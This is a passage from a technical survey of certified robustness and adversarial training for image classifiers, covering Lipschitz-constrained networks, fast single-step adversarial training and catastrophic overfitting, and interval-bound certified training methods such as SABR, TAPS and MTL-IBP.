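They then used this bound in training. At each step they estimated L and added √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the desired certified radius, so the loss was small only if the correct class still scored highest. After this training the product was only about 1.4 times too large, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. The nearest errors that an attack could find were typically at only 1.7 times the certified radius.

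This worked much less well in a deeper network. The median radius was 0.029 with 16 layers on photographs of house numbers. A modified version reached 0.08, but its accuracy was about ten points lower, at 86%.

### Layers that preserve distances

Later researchers mostly limited the constant in advance by giving every layer a factor of at most 1. The product of these factors is then also at most 1, so training requires no estimate of L.

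Layers that are only required not to stretch differences between inputs tend to shrink them. If each of 20 layers shrinks a difference by 10%, only 12% of it reaches the output. The certificate still has to use L = 1, so it guarantees less robustness than the network's actual slope would justify. An orthogonal matrix avoids this shrinkage because it preserves every distance, as a rotation does. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve every distance, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a semi-orthogonal version that never stretches them.

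ReLUs have the same problem. The obvious way to compute |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the layer that turns x into x and −x and the layer that adds the two results each stretch distances by up to √2. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 to meet the limit leaves |x|/2, which has half the allowed slope.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a ReLU network whose weight matrices never lengthen a vector can have slope 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. In an experiment on MNIST with the Lipschitz constant limited to L = 10, the ReLU network's steepest slope was only about 8.

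The alternative, GroupSort, divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. With groups of two, a version called MaxMin, the pair (x, −x) becomes (|x|, −|x|). Subtracting the second value from the first gives 2|x|, and the same two divisions by √2 now leave |x| with its full slope.

ReLUs can also work if the layer keeps a copy of its input. For example, x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which again has full slope. Brau and colleagues prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that networks of such residual layers can approximate any function with a single output and L = 1.

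### Orthogonal convolutions

Most image networks use convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights at every position. Making that grid orthogonal doesn't make the whole operation orthogonal. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) found in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* that orthogonal convolutions form many separate families, at least 578 for 2 × 2 grids with 16 channels. Gradient descent can't cross from one family to another because it moves in small steps. The researchers therefore doubled the number of channels, which lets a single family represent every convolution their method could build with the original number.

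Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, let training choose any weights W and converted them with a formula:

A = W − Wᵀ, Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Q is orthogonal for any W. In two dimensions, A contains one free number. If that number is 0.5, Q is a rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). For a convolution, a Fourier transform first turns the operation into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the formula then makes each of those matrices orthogonal.

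Inverting those matrices takes time, so many later layers try to limit the Lipschitz constant with less computation. AOL (2022) and SLL (2023) rescale the weights so that a layer can't increase the distance between two inputs. BRO, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, uses reflections. The paper's loss also puts less weight on images whose margin is already large, so training can concentrate on the others. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

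### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compared their networks with earlier ones. In the table, LiResNet is a residual network from the same group, and BRONet uses the BRO layer. The last three columns give certified accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
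| Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL, 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet, 2024 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated pictures, 2026 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

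A second comparison suggests that nearly all of this progress came from network design, training and data rather than from the newer layers. With newer network designs and extra training images from a diffusion model, seven ways of limiting the layers' Lipschitz constant all reached a certified accuracy between 76.4% and 78.3% at radius 0.14. The Cayley layer from 2021 reached 77.7%, up from 61.4% in its original network.

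The generated images alone raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by six points at radius 0.14. Without them, further enlarging the network raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, the same overfitting seen in adversarial training. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much data.

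### Two billion parameters on ImageNet

The largest of these networks is a version of LipNeXt with two billion parameters. Earlier methods convert unconstrained weights into orthogonal ones throughout training. LipNeXt instead starts with orthogonal matrices and changes each one by a small rotation at every step. Small rotations take little compute to approximate, and the program corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

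LipNeXt also drops convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip the sign of its values. The network therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the results with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

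| ImageNet network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean | Certified at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3% at this radius, which holds against BRONet trained without generated images. Their network leads BRONet trained with such images by half a percentage point, despite being about 23 times as large. The advantage is clearer at radius 1.0, where a separately trained two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 22.4% and LiResNet 14.2%.

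Widening the network seems to help. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling its width raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the gains hadn't levelled off. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers.

### One pass or many thousands of votes

Smoothing still certifies far more pictures. These are results for ImageNet at radius 1.0, with the smoothing figures from the studies described earlier.

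| Method | Clean | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, noise training | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Smoothing, SmoothAdv | 53.6% | 43.3% |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoising | 74.4% | 52.4% |

The result is the same at radius 0.14. Diffusion denoising certified 64.4% at radius 0.5, and those certificates also hold at 0.14, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv with extra data certified 63% at radius 0.5 in 2019, while the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing studies usually test at most 1,000 images, but a gap of 30 points on ImageNet is much too large to be explained by the small sample.

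Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method. If p is the share of noisy copies that get a certain label, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network is. Because the noise sets this limit, the base network can use any layers. In a Lipschitz network, every layer has to be limited, which rules out standard attention, the central component of transformers, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The wider choice of layers probably explains much of smoothing's lead.

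A Lipschitz network gives both the label and the certified radius in one run. Smoothing takes thousands of runs, which makes it too slow for a camera that needs a guarantee with every frame, and its certificate can occasionally be wrong.

### When the arithmetic is wrong

The Lipschitz certificate is deterministic, but it depends on a correct value of L. The power method, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, it underestimates L, which makes the certified radius too large.

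Brau and colleagues describe the possible effects of flaws in a certifying program. Researchers who built and formally verified their own certifier found exploitable flaws in the published code of GloRo, a Lipschitz training method from 2021. In one of their demonstrations, a network was certified on 98.42% of MNIST digits at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

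Rounding can make a certificate false even when L is correct, a problem that also affects other verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that used exact arithmetic, because the network itself rounded. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to get false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole ball separately and allows for it in the certificate. LipNeXt needs particular care because Hu and colleagues trained it in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

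### Why ℓ∞ remains harder

The margin argument also works for ℓ∞ balls if L is measured by the largest change in any coordinate instead of by Euclidean length. A perturbation of size ε can then lower the correct score by up to Lε and raise a wrong one by up to Lε, so the certified radius is margin / (2L).

Building the network is the difficult part. To keep L at 1, the absolute values of the weights into each unit must sum to at most 1. An orthogonal matrix can mix thousands of values thoroughly and preserve every Euclidean distance, but the only square matrices that preserve every ℓ∞ distance are those that reorder the values and flip some signs. Under the weight limit, a layer that mixes values must therefore shrink some differences.

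Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks with this limit on the weights can still approximate every function that satisfies the ℓ∞ condition with L = 1. But they tested ℓ∞ robustness only on MNIST, and found that networks were often easier to train with Euclidean limits.

The other option is to convert a Euclidean certificate by dividing its radius by √d, as with smoothing. The median radius of 1.02 that Tsuzuku and colleagues reached on MNIST becomes 0.036. With the same network design, Wong and Kolter had certified over 94% of the digits at a radius of 0.1.

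On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ guarantees converted from Euclidean ones have improved but remain weak. A Euclidean ball of radius 108/255 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.95 grey levels, so the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of pictures at almost ε = 2/255. That is about ten points below the 66% that a verifier certified for a network trained with an interval-based method, although LipNeXt is more accurate on clean pictures and was trained with generated data. At ε = 8/255, the required Euclidean radius is 1.74, four times the largest in the CIFAR-10 table.

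## Faster adversarial training and its sudden failures, 2019–2026

Adversarial training offers no guarantees, but the networks it produces resist attacks well. Its main practical drawback is the computation it requires. An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and every attack step adds another of each. An update therefore takes 11 of each with a ten-step PGD attack, and 2 of each with a single-step attack such as FGSM. Single-step training needs twice as much computation as ordinary training, but less than a fifth as much as ten-step training.

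Researchers knew by 2017 that networks trained on plain FGSM often had no resistance to PGD. From 2019 they looked for ways to keep the speed of FGSM training without losing robustness.

### Using one gradient twice

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training wastes computation. Updating the weights already requires sending gradients backwards through every layer. Continuing one step further, to the pixels, also gives the gradient that an attacker needs, with almost no extra computation.

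That gives only one attack step per weight update, which was known to be too weak. Shafahi and colleagues therefore trained on the same batch m times in a row. Each repeat updates the weights and moves every pixel value by a full step of ε, clipped to the ball, so the attack builds up over the repeats. They divided the number of passes through the data by m to keep the total updates unchanged.

With m = 8 repeats on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Under a PGD attack with ten restarts, the network classified 46.3% of pictures correctly, while the PGD-trained network classified 45.5% correctly. Reducing m to 2 lowered robust accuracy to 33.4% but raised clean accuracy from 86.0% to 91.5%. Shafahi and colleagues also trained a robust ImageNet network in two days on four graphics cards; earlier groups had used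 53 and 128 cards.

### One step from a random start

When "free" training moves on to a new batch, it keeps the perturbation from the old one. A picture of a frog may start with a pattern computed for a lorry. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that such a pattern could be useful in itself, and guessed that it helped only because it wasn't zero. If so, random noise should do just as well. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their update goes like this:

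1. Add a random amount between −8 and +8 grey levels to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every value by a step of α = 10 levels in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Clip any value that is now more than 8 levels from its original.
4. Update the weights on the resulting picture.

Depending on the random start, a value can end up inside the ball or at its edge.

The starting point and the step size both matter a lot. Wong and colleagues tested each variant against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

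| Single-step training, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the unaltered picture, α = 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Start from the previous batch's pattern, α = 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random start, α = 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, α = 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, α = 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

A step of 16 levels reaches the edge of the ball from any starting point, so in both failed variants every pixel value changes by the full 8 levels.

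Wong and colleagues used an exact verifier to show that single-step training made small MNIST networks robust rather than merely hiding their gradients. At ε = 0.1, the verifier proved 96.8% of the digits safe for the single-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

### How much of the speed came from the attack

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, while the original PGD code took more than three days on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from changes unrelated to the attack. They used a smaller network, 16-bit arithmetic for much of the computation, and a learning rate that rises steadily from zero and then falls back, which lets training finish in far fewer passes over the data. They applied the same techniques to the other methods.

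| Method | Passes through the data | Minutes to reach 45% |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with 7 steps, original settings | 205 | 4,966 |
| PGD with 7 steps, fast settings | 10 | 17.5 |
| "Free" training, fast settings | 80 | 17.4 |
| One step from a random start, fast settings | 15 | 6.3 |

The fast settings made PGD training about 284 times faster. Replacing PGD with a single step then saved a further factor of 2.8.

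The settings also affect accuracy. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD training with the fast settings for 69 minutes, it reached 50.69%, over four points more than the best single-step network. They described single-step training as equally effective, which is true if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry's group reported for PGD training in 2017.

On ImageNet, their single-step training took 12 hours on four graphics cards. The network had 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. "Free" training took 52 hours to reach 43.3% and 31.1%, but its clean accuracy was between three and five points higher. The lower-precision arithmetic alone cut the time for "free" training from 52 hours to 39.

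### The collapse

The zeros in the table of variants come from catastrophic overfitting, a term coined by Wong and colleagues. A network trained on single-step attacks becomes steadily more robust for a while, then loses all its robustness to PGD, often within one pass through the data.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about as high as such networks score on clean images. Someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

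The collapse is much more sudden than robust overfitting, but stopping early helps here too. Wong and colleagues tested the network with PGD on a few training pictures during training and stopped when it began to fail. With early stopping, the run whose attacks started at the unaltered picture reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy because training was unfinished.

### Why one large step can miss

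FGSM finds the worst change in the ball if the loss is linear there, but it can overshoot if the loss is curved. Suppose that the loss along the attack direction rises by t(8 − t) after a change of t grey levels. The loss peaks at t = 4 and returns to its original value at t = 8. FGSM follows the initial upward slope in a single step to t = 8, where the picture is no harder than the original. PGD with steps of 2 levels stops at the peak. Training on the FGSM picture does nothing to lower that peak.

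Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature by comparing the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 at the collapse.

The same thing happened in a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. No particular filters were identified as the cause in deep networks.

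Andriushchenko and Flammarion think a random start followed by clipping helps because it makes the average change shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. With α = 10, the typical change is about 7 levels per value instead of 8. Plain FGSM with a 7-level step and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start, with early stopping in both cases. Wong and colleagues had thought the random start helped by showing the network a greater variety of changes. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with ten-step PGD but pushed the change in every pixel value to the full +8 or −8 levels at the end. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so changes from the interior of the ball weren't needed.

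### GradAlign and N-FGSM

If curvature causes the collapse, training can penalise it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds to the loss

λ · (1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)))

where ℓ is the loss on the picture x, η is a random change within the ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. To reduce it, the program has to differentiate a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

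de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got a similar result without the extra cost. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, takes a step of ε from the noisy picture, and leaves out the clipping. At ε = 8/255, a value can end up as much as 24 levels from its original. They treat the noise as a way of varying the training data and not as part of the attack, so they see no reason to keep it inside the ball. Clipping would also undo part of the step.

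N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts help by shortening the change. Its typical change is about 12 levels per value, longer than plain FGSM's, yet it doesn't collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around their networks stayed smooth, much as with GradAlign, and suggest that strong noise flattens the loss indirectly. This agrees with Bishop's 1995 result that noise acts as a penalty on sensitivity. So curvature may still explain the collapses, but the length of the change can't fully explain them.

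The noise has to grow with the step size. With noise fixed at up to ε, increasing the step from 1.25ε to 1.5ε reduced robust accuracy from 49.7% to zero.

### The radius at which each method fails

This table gives accuracy under PGD for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each trained and tested at the same ε without early stopping. The N-FGSM row comes from de Jorge and colleagues, and the others come from Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Training compute is relative to plain FGSM; for the two PGD rows, it is a count of passes.

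| Method | Cost | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Above 6/255 |
| Random start | 1 | 45.1% | 0.0% | From 10/255 |
| "Free" training, m = 8 | 1.6 | 45.9% | 0.0% | By 16/255 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 1.5 | 48.4% | 9.9% | By 16/255, in some runs |
| GradAlign | 3 | 47.6% | 28.9% | None up to 32/255 |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 48.1% | 27.7% | None up to 24/255 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.2% | None up to 16/255 |

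Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scored 44.4% at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255, slightly ahead of GradAlign's 44.1% and 18.4%.

These limits vary with the dataset, the network and the length of training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, training with a random start had already collapsed at 8/255. With VGG-16, a different network design, plain FGSM still worked at 8/255 and failed at 10/255. Longer training makes a collapse more likely, and when de Jorge and colleagues trained for longer, GradAlign at its usual strength for 8/255 failed to prevent one.

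Larger networks seem more fragile. On WideResNet-28-10, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise in N-FGSM at 16/255. GradAlign needed a stronger penalty on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN they found no GradAlign setting that worked well at 6/255 or above.

On ImageNet the two groups got opposite results. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM kept 20.6% robust accuracy, while FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1%. De Jorge and colleagues, who had changed the learning-rate schedule, found 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.5% with the random start. The schedule change may explain the reversal. Chance could also have contributed, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion said that repeating their ImageNet runs with different random seeds would take too much computation.

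### Causes proposed since 2025

Later researchers have looked for earlier signs of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, which are training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these appear before the collapse, and penalizing them is meant to prevent it.

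*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. In this explanation, the network overfits to the attack pattern and treats it as a trigger. This is plausible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its pattern, so the pattern can reveal the label. It would also explain how accuracy under FGSM can suddenly double. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that collapsed networks have almost completely lost the features that several classes share, but this loss could equally be a consequence of the collapse or a cause.

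Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Within 100 batches, the current network's accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46%. Pan then moved step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. If the loss barely changes along this path, it does little to push the weights back.

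The flat loss is surprising, because accuracy under FGSM rises so much at a collapse that the loss on FGSM pictures should fall. Some of the flatness may come from Pan's use of strong label smoothing, which assigns part of the target probability to the other classes. This keeps the loss fairly high even when the network is right and narrows its range.

Pan's remedy is to run PGD on held-out pictures after each pass and return to the averaged weights if accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best. One run recovered this way and finished at 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run reset one pass later, when the averaged weights were already damaged, and finished at 7.9%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training because the averaged weights eventually drift too, so Pan combined it with a training loss that keeps the scores on clean and attacked pictures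 close together. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with this combination collapsed, but Pan points out that four runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

*SORA* (2026) sorts the many other remedies into groups that include added randomness and step sizes that adapt during training. Some researchers have also borrowed losses from certified training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the FGSM step, which changes every pixel by the same amount, with one based on a different norm. This method also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 at one setting.

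### The remaining gap to multi-step training

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026), by Chao Pan and Xin Yao, trained the competing methods under one protocol. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks (a close variant for TinyImageNet). LIET and FGSM-PGI are recent single-step methods. The last row is Pan's method with the reset.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
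|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| Random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |

PGD with averaged weights is the fairer baseline because the protocol also keeps averaged weights for the fast methods. Averaging added six points to PGD on CIFAR-10, which is more than the gap between PGD and any single-step method here except the plain random start. Compared with averaged PGD, LIET is half a point behind on CIFAR-10 and level on TinyImageNet, and Pan's method is level or slightly ahead.

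Some caution is warranted because Pan designed the winning method, co-wrote the benchmark and helped develop LIET. The protocol also keeps the version of each network that did best on held-out images, so a run that collapsed late can still get a respectable score. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10 this way, although its final networks give no useful protection against PGD.

The time saved has shrunk as the methods improved. On CIFAR-10, PGD with averaged weights took just under two hours, and the best earlier single-step methods took a third to a half of that. Pan's method takes about an hour, because each update needs three forward passes.

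The near-tie also holds only for small networks at ε = 8/255. At 16/255, ten-step PGD training was still more than four points ahead of GradAlign and N-FGSM when tested with PGD. De Jorge and colleagues found the collapse harder to prevent in larger networks, and the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is far larger than a ResNet-18.

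## Certified training that combines attacks with interval bounds, 2022–2026

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are nearly impossible to verify, while interval training (IBP) makes verification easy but reduces accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) trained the same seven-layer network both ways on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. The adversarially trained (PGD) network classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but a verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The IBP network classified only 67.49% of clean images correctly, but the verifier certified 55.99% of the test images.

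Since 2022, the best certified ReLU networks have mostly come from training on a value between the loss an attack finds, which can underestimate the worst-case loss, and the interval bound, which usually overestimates it.

### SABR: intervals over a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, computed intervals for only a small part of the ball. Their method, SABR, works like this:

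1. Run a PGD attack in the full ball of radius ε and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Draw a box of half-width λε around that point, where λ is a fixed fraction.
3. Shift the box towards the original picture, just far enough to fit inside the ball.
4. Pass intervals for this box through the network, and update the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

The earlier two-unit network has output y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and margin 2.5 − y. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so ε = 1. The exact maximum of y is 2, and the interval bound is 4. If λ = 0.5 and the attack finds the point (1, 0), where y = 2, the box has half-width 0.5 and its centre moves to (0.5, 0). So x₁ lies between 0 and 1, and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can exceed 1.5, so the interval bound on this box is 3. For general λ the bound is 2 + 2λ, which equals the attack's value at λ = 0 and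 the full interval bound at λ = 1.

A small box helps even more in a deep network. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers made the intervals 10 to 100 times wider. They also proved that, when off units outnumber on units in a certain sense, the average width after a ReLU layer grows faster than the width before it, so halving the box more than halves the output width. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 2/255, λ was 0.05, so the box extended only a tenth of a grey level from its centre.

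At this ε, SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for the best published IBP network. At 8/255 the gains were much smaller, with clean accuracy rising from 48.94% to 52.38% and certified accuracy from 34.97% to 35.13%.

With ε = 2/255, about 26% of the hidden units in the IBP network were active for a typical picture, compared with 36% for SABR and 37% for PGD training. Over the whole ε-ball, 1.2% of the IBP network's units were unstable, compared with 3.7% of SABR's and 65.5% of the PGD network's. SABR therefore keeps nearly as many units active as PGD training does, but leaves a verifier far fewer units to split into cases.

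### Why a low training loss proves nothing

In plain IBP training, an interval loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) proves that an image is safe, because every lower bound on the margin must then be above zero. A low SABR loss does not prove this, because SABR's box covers only part of the ball and the worst point may lie outside the box.

This can happen even in the two-unit network. Suppose the attack starts at (−1, 0), where both units are off. The gradient is zero, so the attack never moves. With λ = 0.5, the box is centred at (−0.5, 0), and the intervals give y ≤ 1, although the true maximum is 2. If the margin were 1.9 − y, the SABR loss would be only 0.34, yet the network would fail at (1, 0).

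Researchers call such losses unsound. The final certificates can still be sound, because a separate verifier checks the whole ball around each test picture after training, but the result then depends on that verifier. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the share of pictures that intervals could certify fell quickly, even though training had used intervals. With MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, the certified share rose at first, then fell once training did too little to make the network verifiable. For plain IBP networks, the choice of verifier made little difference. Much of the progress since 2022 therefore depends on better verifiers developed around the same time.

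### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

SABR uses intervals in every layer. TAPS, introduced in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), instead splits the network in two. It passes intervals for the full ball through the early layers to get a box of possible hidden values, then runs PGD inside that box to attack the later layers.

Suppose the intervals place two hidden units h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 2, and the later layers compute ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁), which equals |h₁ − h₂|. Intervals bound each ReLU by 2 and the sum by 4. An attack inside the box finds the true maximum of 2, for example at h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0. In a larger network, the box also contains hidden values that no allowed picture can produce, so the first half of the calculation overestimates the loss. The attack may miss the worst point in the box, so the second half underestimates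 the loss, which partly cancels the first error.

Training both halves together requires a gradient through the attack. If the attack chooses a value v between the bounds l and u, the program needs to know how v would change if l moved. Mao and colleagues supply a made-up slope:

max(0, 1 − 2(v − l)/(u − l))

The slope is 1 when v is at the lower bound, ½ when it is a quarter of the way up, and 0 from the midpoint onwards. The rule for the upper bound is the mirror image. COLT, a method from 2020, also attacked hidden layers but had no such link, so it had to train the network in stages. Training a four-layer network this way took almost two days.

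TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong class, since the hidden values that most raise the score of "1" relative to "7" may not be those that most raise the score of "9". With a single attack for all wrong classes and only one ReLU layer in the second half of the network, training on MNIST reached only 31% clean accuracy.

On a small MNIST network, the TAPS loss was by far the closest to the true worst-case loss, with an average error about a fifth of SABR's. For training, Mao and colleagues multiply it by the ordinary IBP loss and adjust how much each factor contributes to the gradient. Their MNIST results at ε = 0.3 support combining the two losses.

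| Training loss | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Average verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 2.3 s |
| Both, TAPS weight 5 | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 6.9 s |
| Both, TAPS weight 20 | 98.8% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS alone | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817 s |

The last two rows cover only part of the test set because verification had a two-day limit. The TAPS-only network may well be the most robust of the four, since it did best under attack, but the verifier could prove very little about it. Besides estimating the worst-case loss accurately, training therefore has to make the network easy to verify, which the interval term does.

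STAPS starts TAPS from SABR's small box. It reached 79.76% clean and 62.98% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, slightly higher than SABR on both.

### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP: weighted combinations

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, found that much simpler combinations worked at least as well. Let m_attack be the margin at the attacked picture, m_interval the interval bound on the margin, and L the cross-entropy loss. Their two main methods minimise

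CC-IBP: L( (1 − α) · m_attack + α · m_interval )
MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L(m_attack) + α · L(m_interval)

CC-IBP averages the attack and interval margins and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP computes a loss from each margin and then averages the two losses. The weight α in these averages stays constant throughout training. In the two-unit network, m_attack is 0.5 if the attack succeeds, and m_interval is −1.5.

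| Loss on the two-unit network | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack alone | 0.47 |
| SABR, λ = ½ | 0.97 |
| CC-IBP, α = ½ | 0.97 |
| MTL-IBP, α = ½ | 1.09 |
| Intervals alone | 1.70 |

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss while keeping it between the two. CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR are all expressive. The researchers argue that this adjustability matters more than the exact formula. Their results support this, since three simple expressive losses, including one that averages the logarithms of the two losses, matched or beat the more elaborate methods.

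They also tested the common assumption that a better estimate of the worst-case loss gives a better network. For CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, it often didn't. In the table, the attack found the true worst case, so its loss of 0.47 is exact, but minimising that loss alone is just adversarial training. The best α also depends on the verifier, since a weaker verifier needs a network trained with more weight on the interval bounds.

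### Intervals as a cure for single-step collapse

De Palma and colleagues used a single FGSM step from a random start in most of their experiments. In ordinary adversarial training, this kind of attack can cause catastrophic overfitting.

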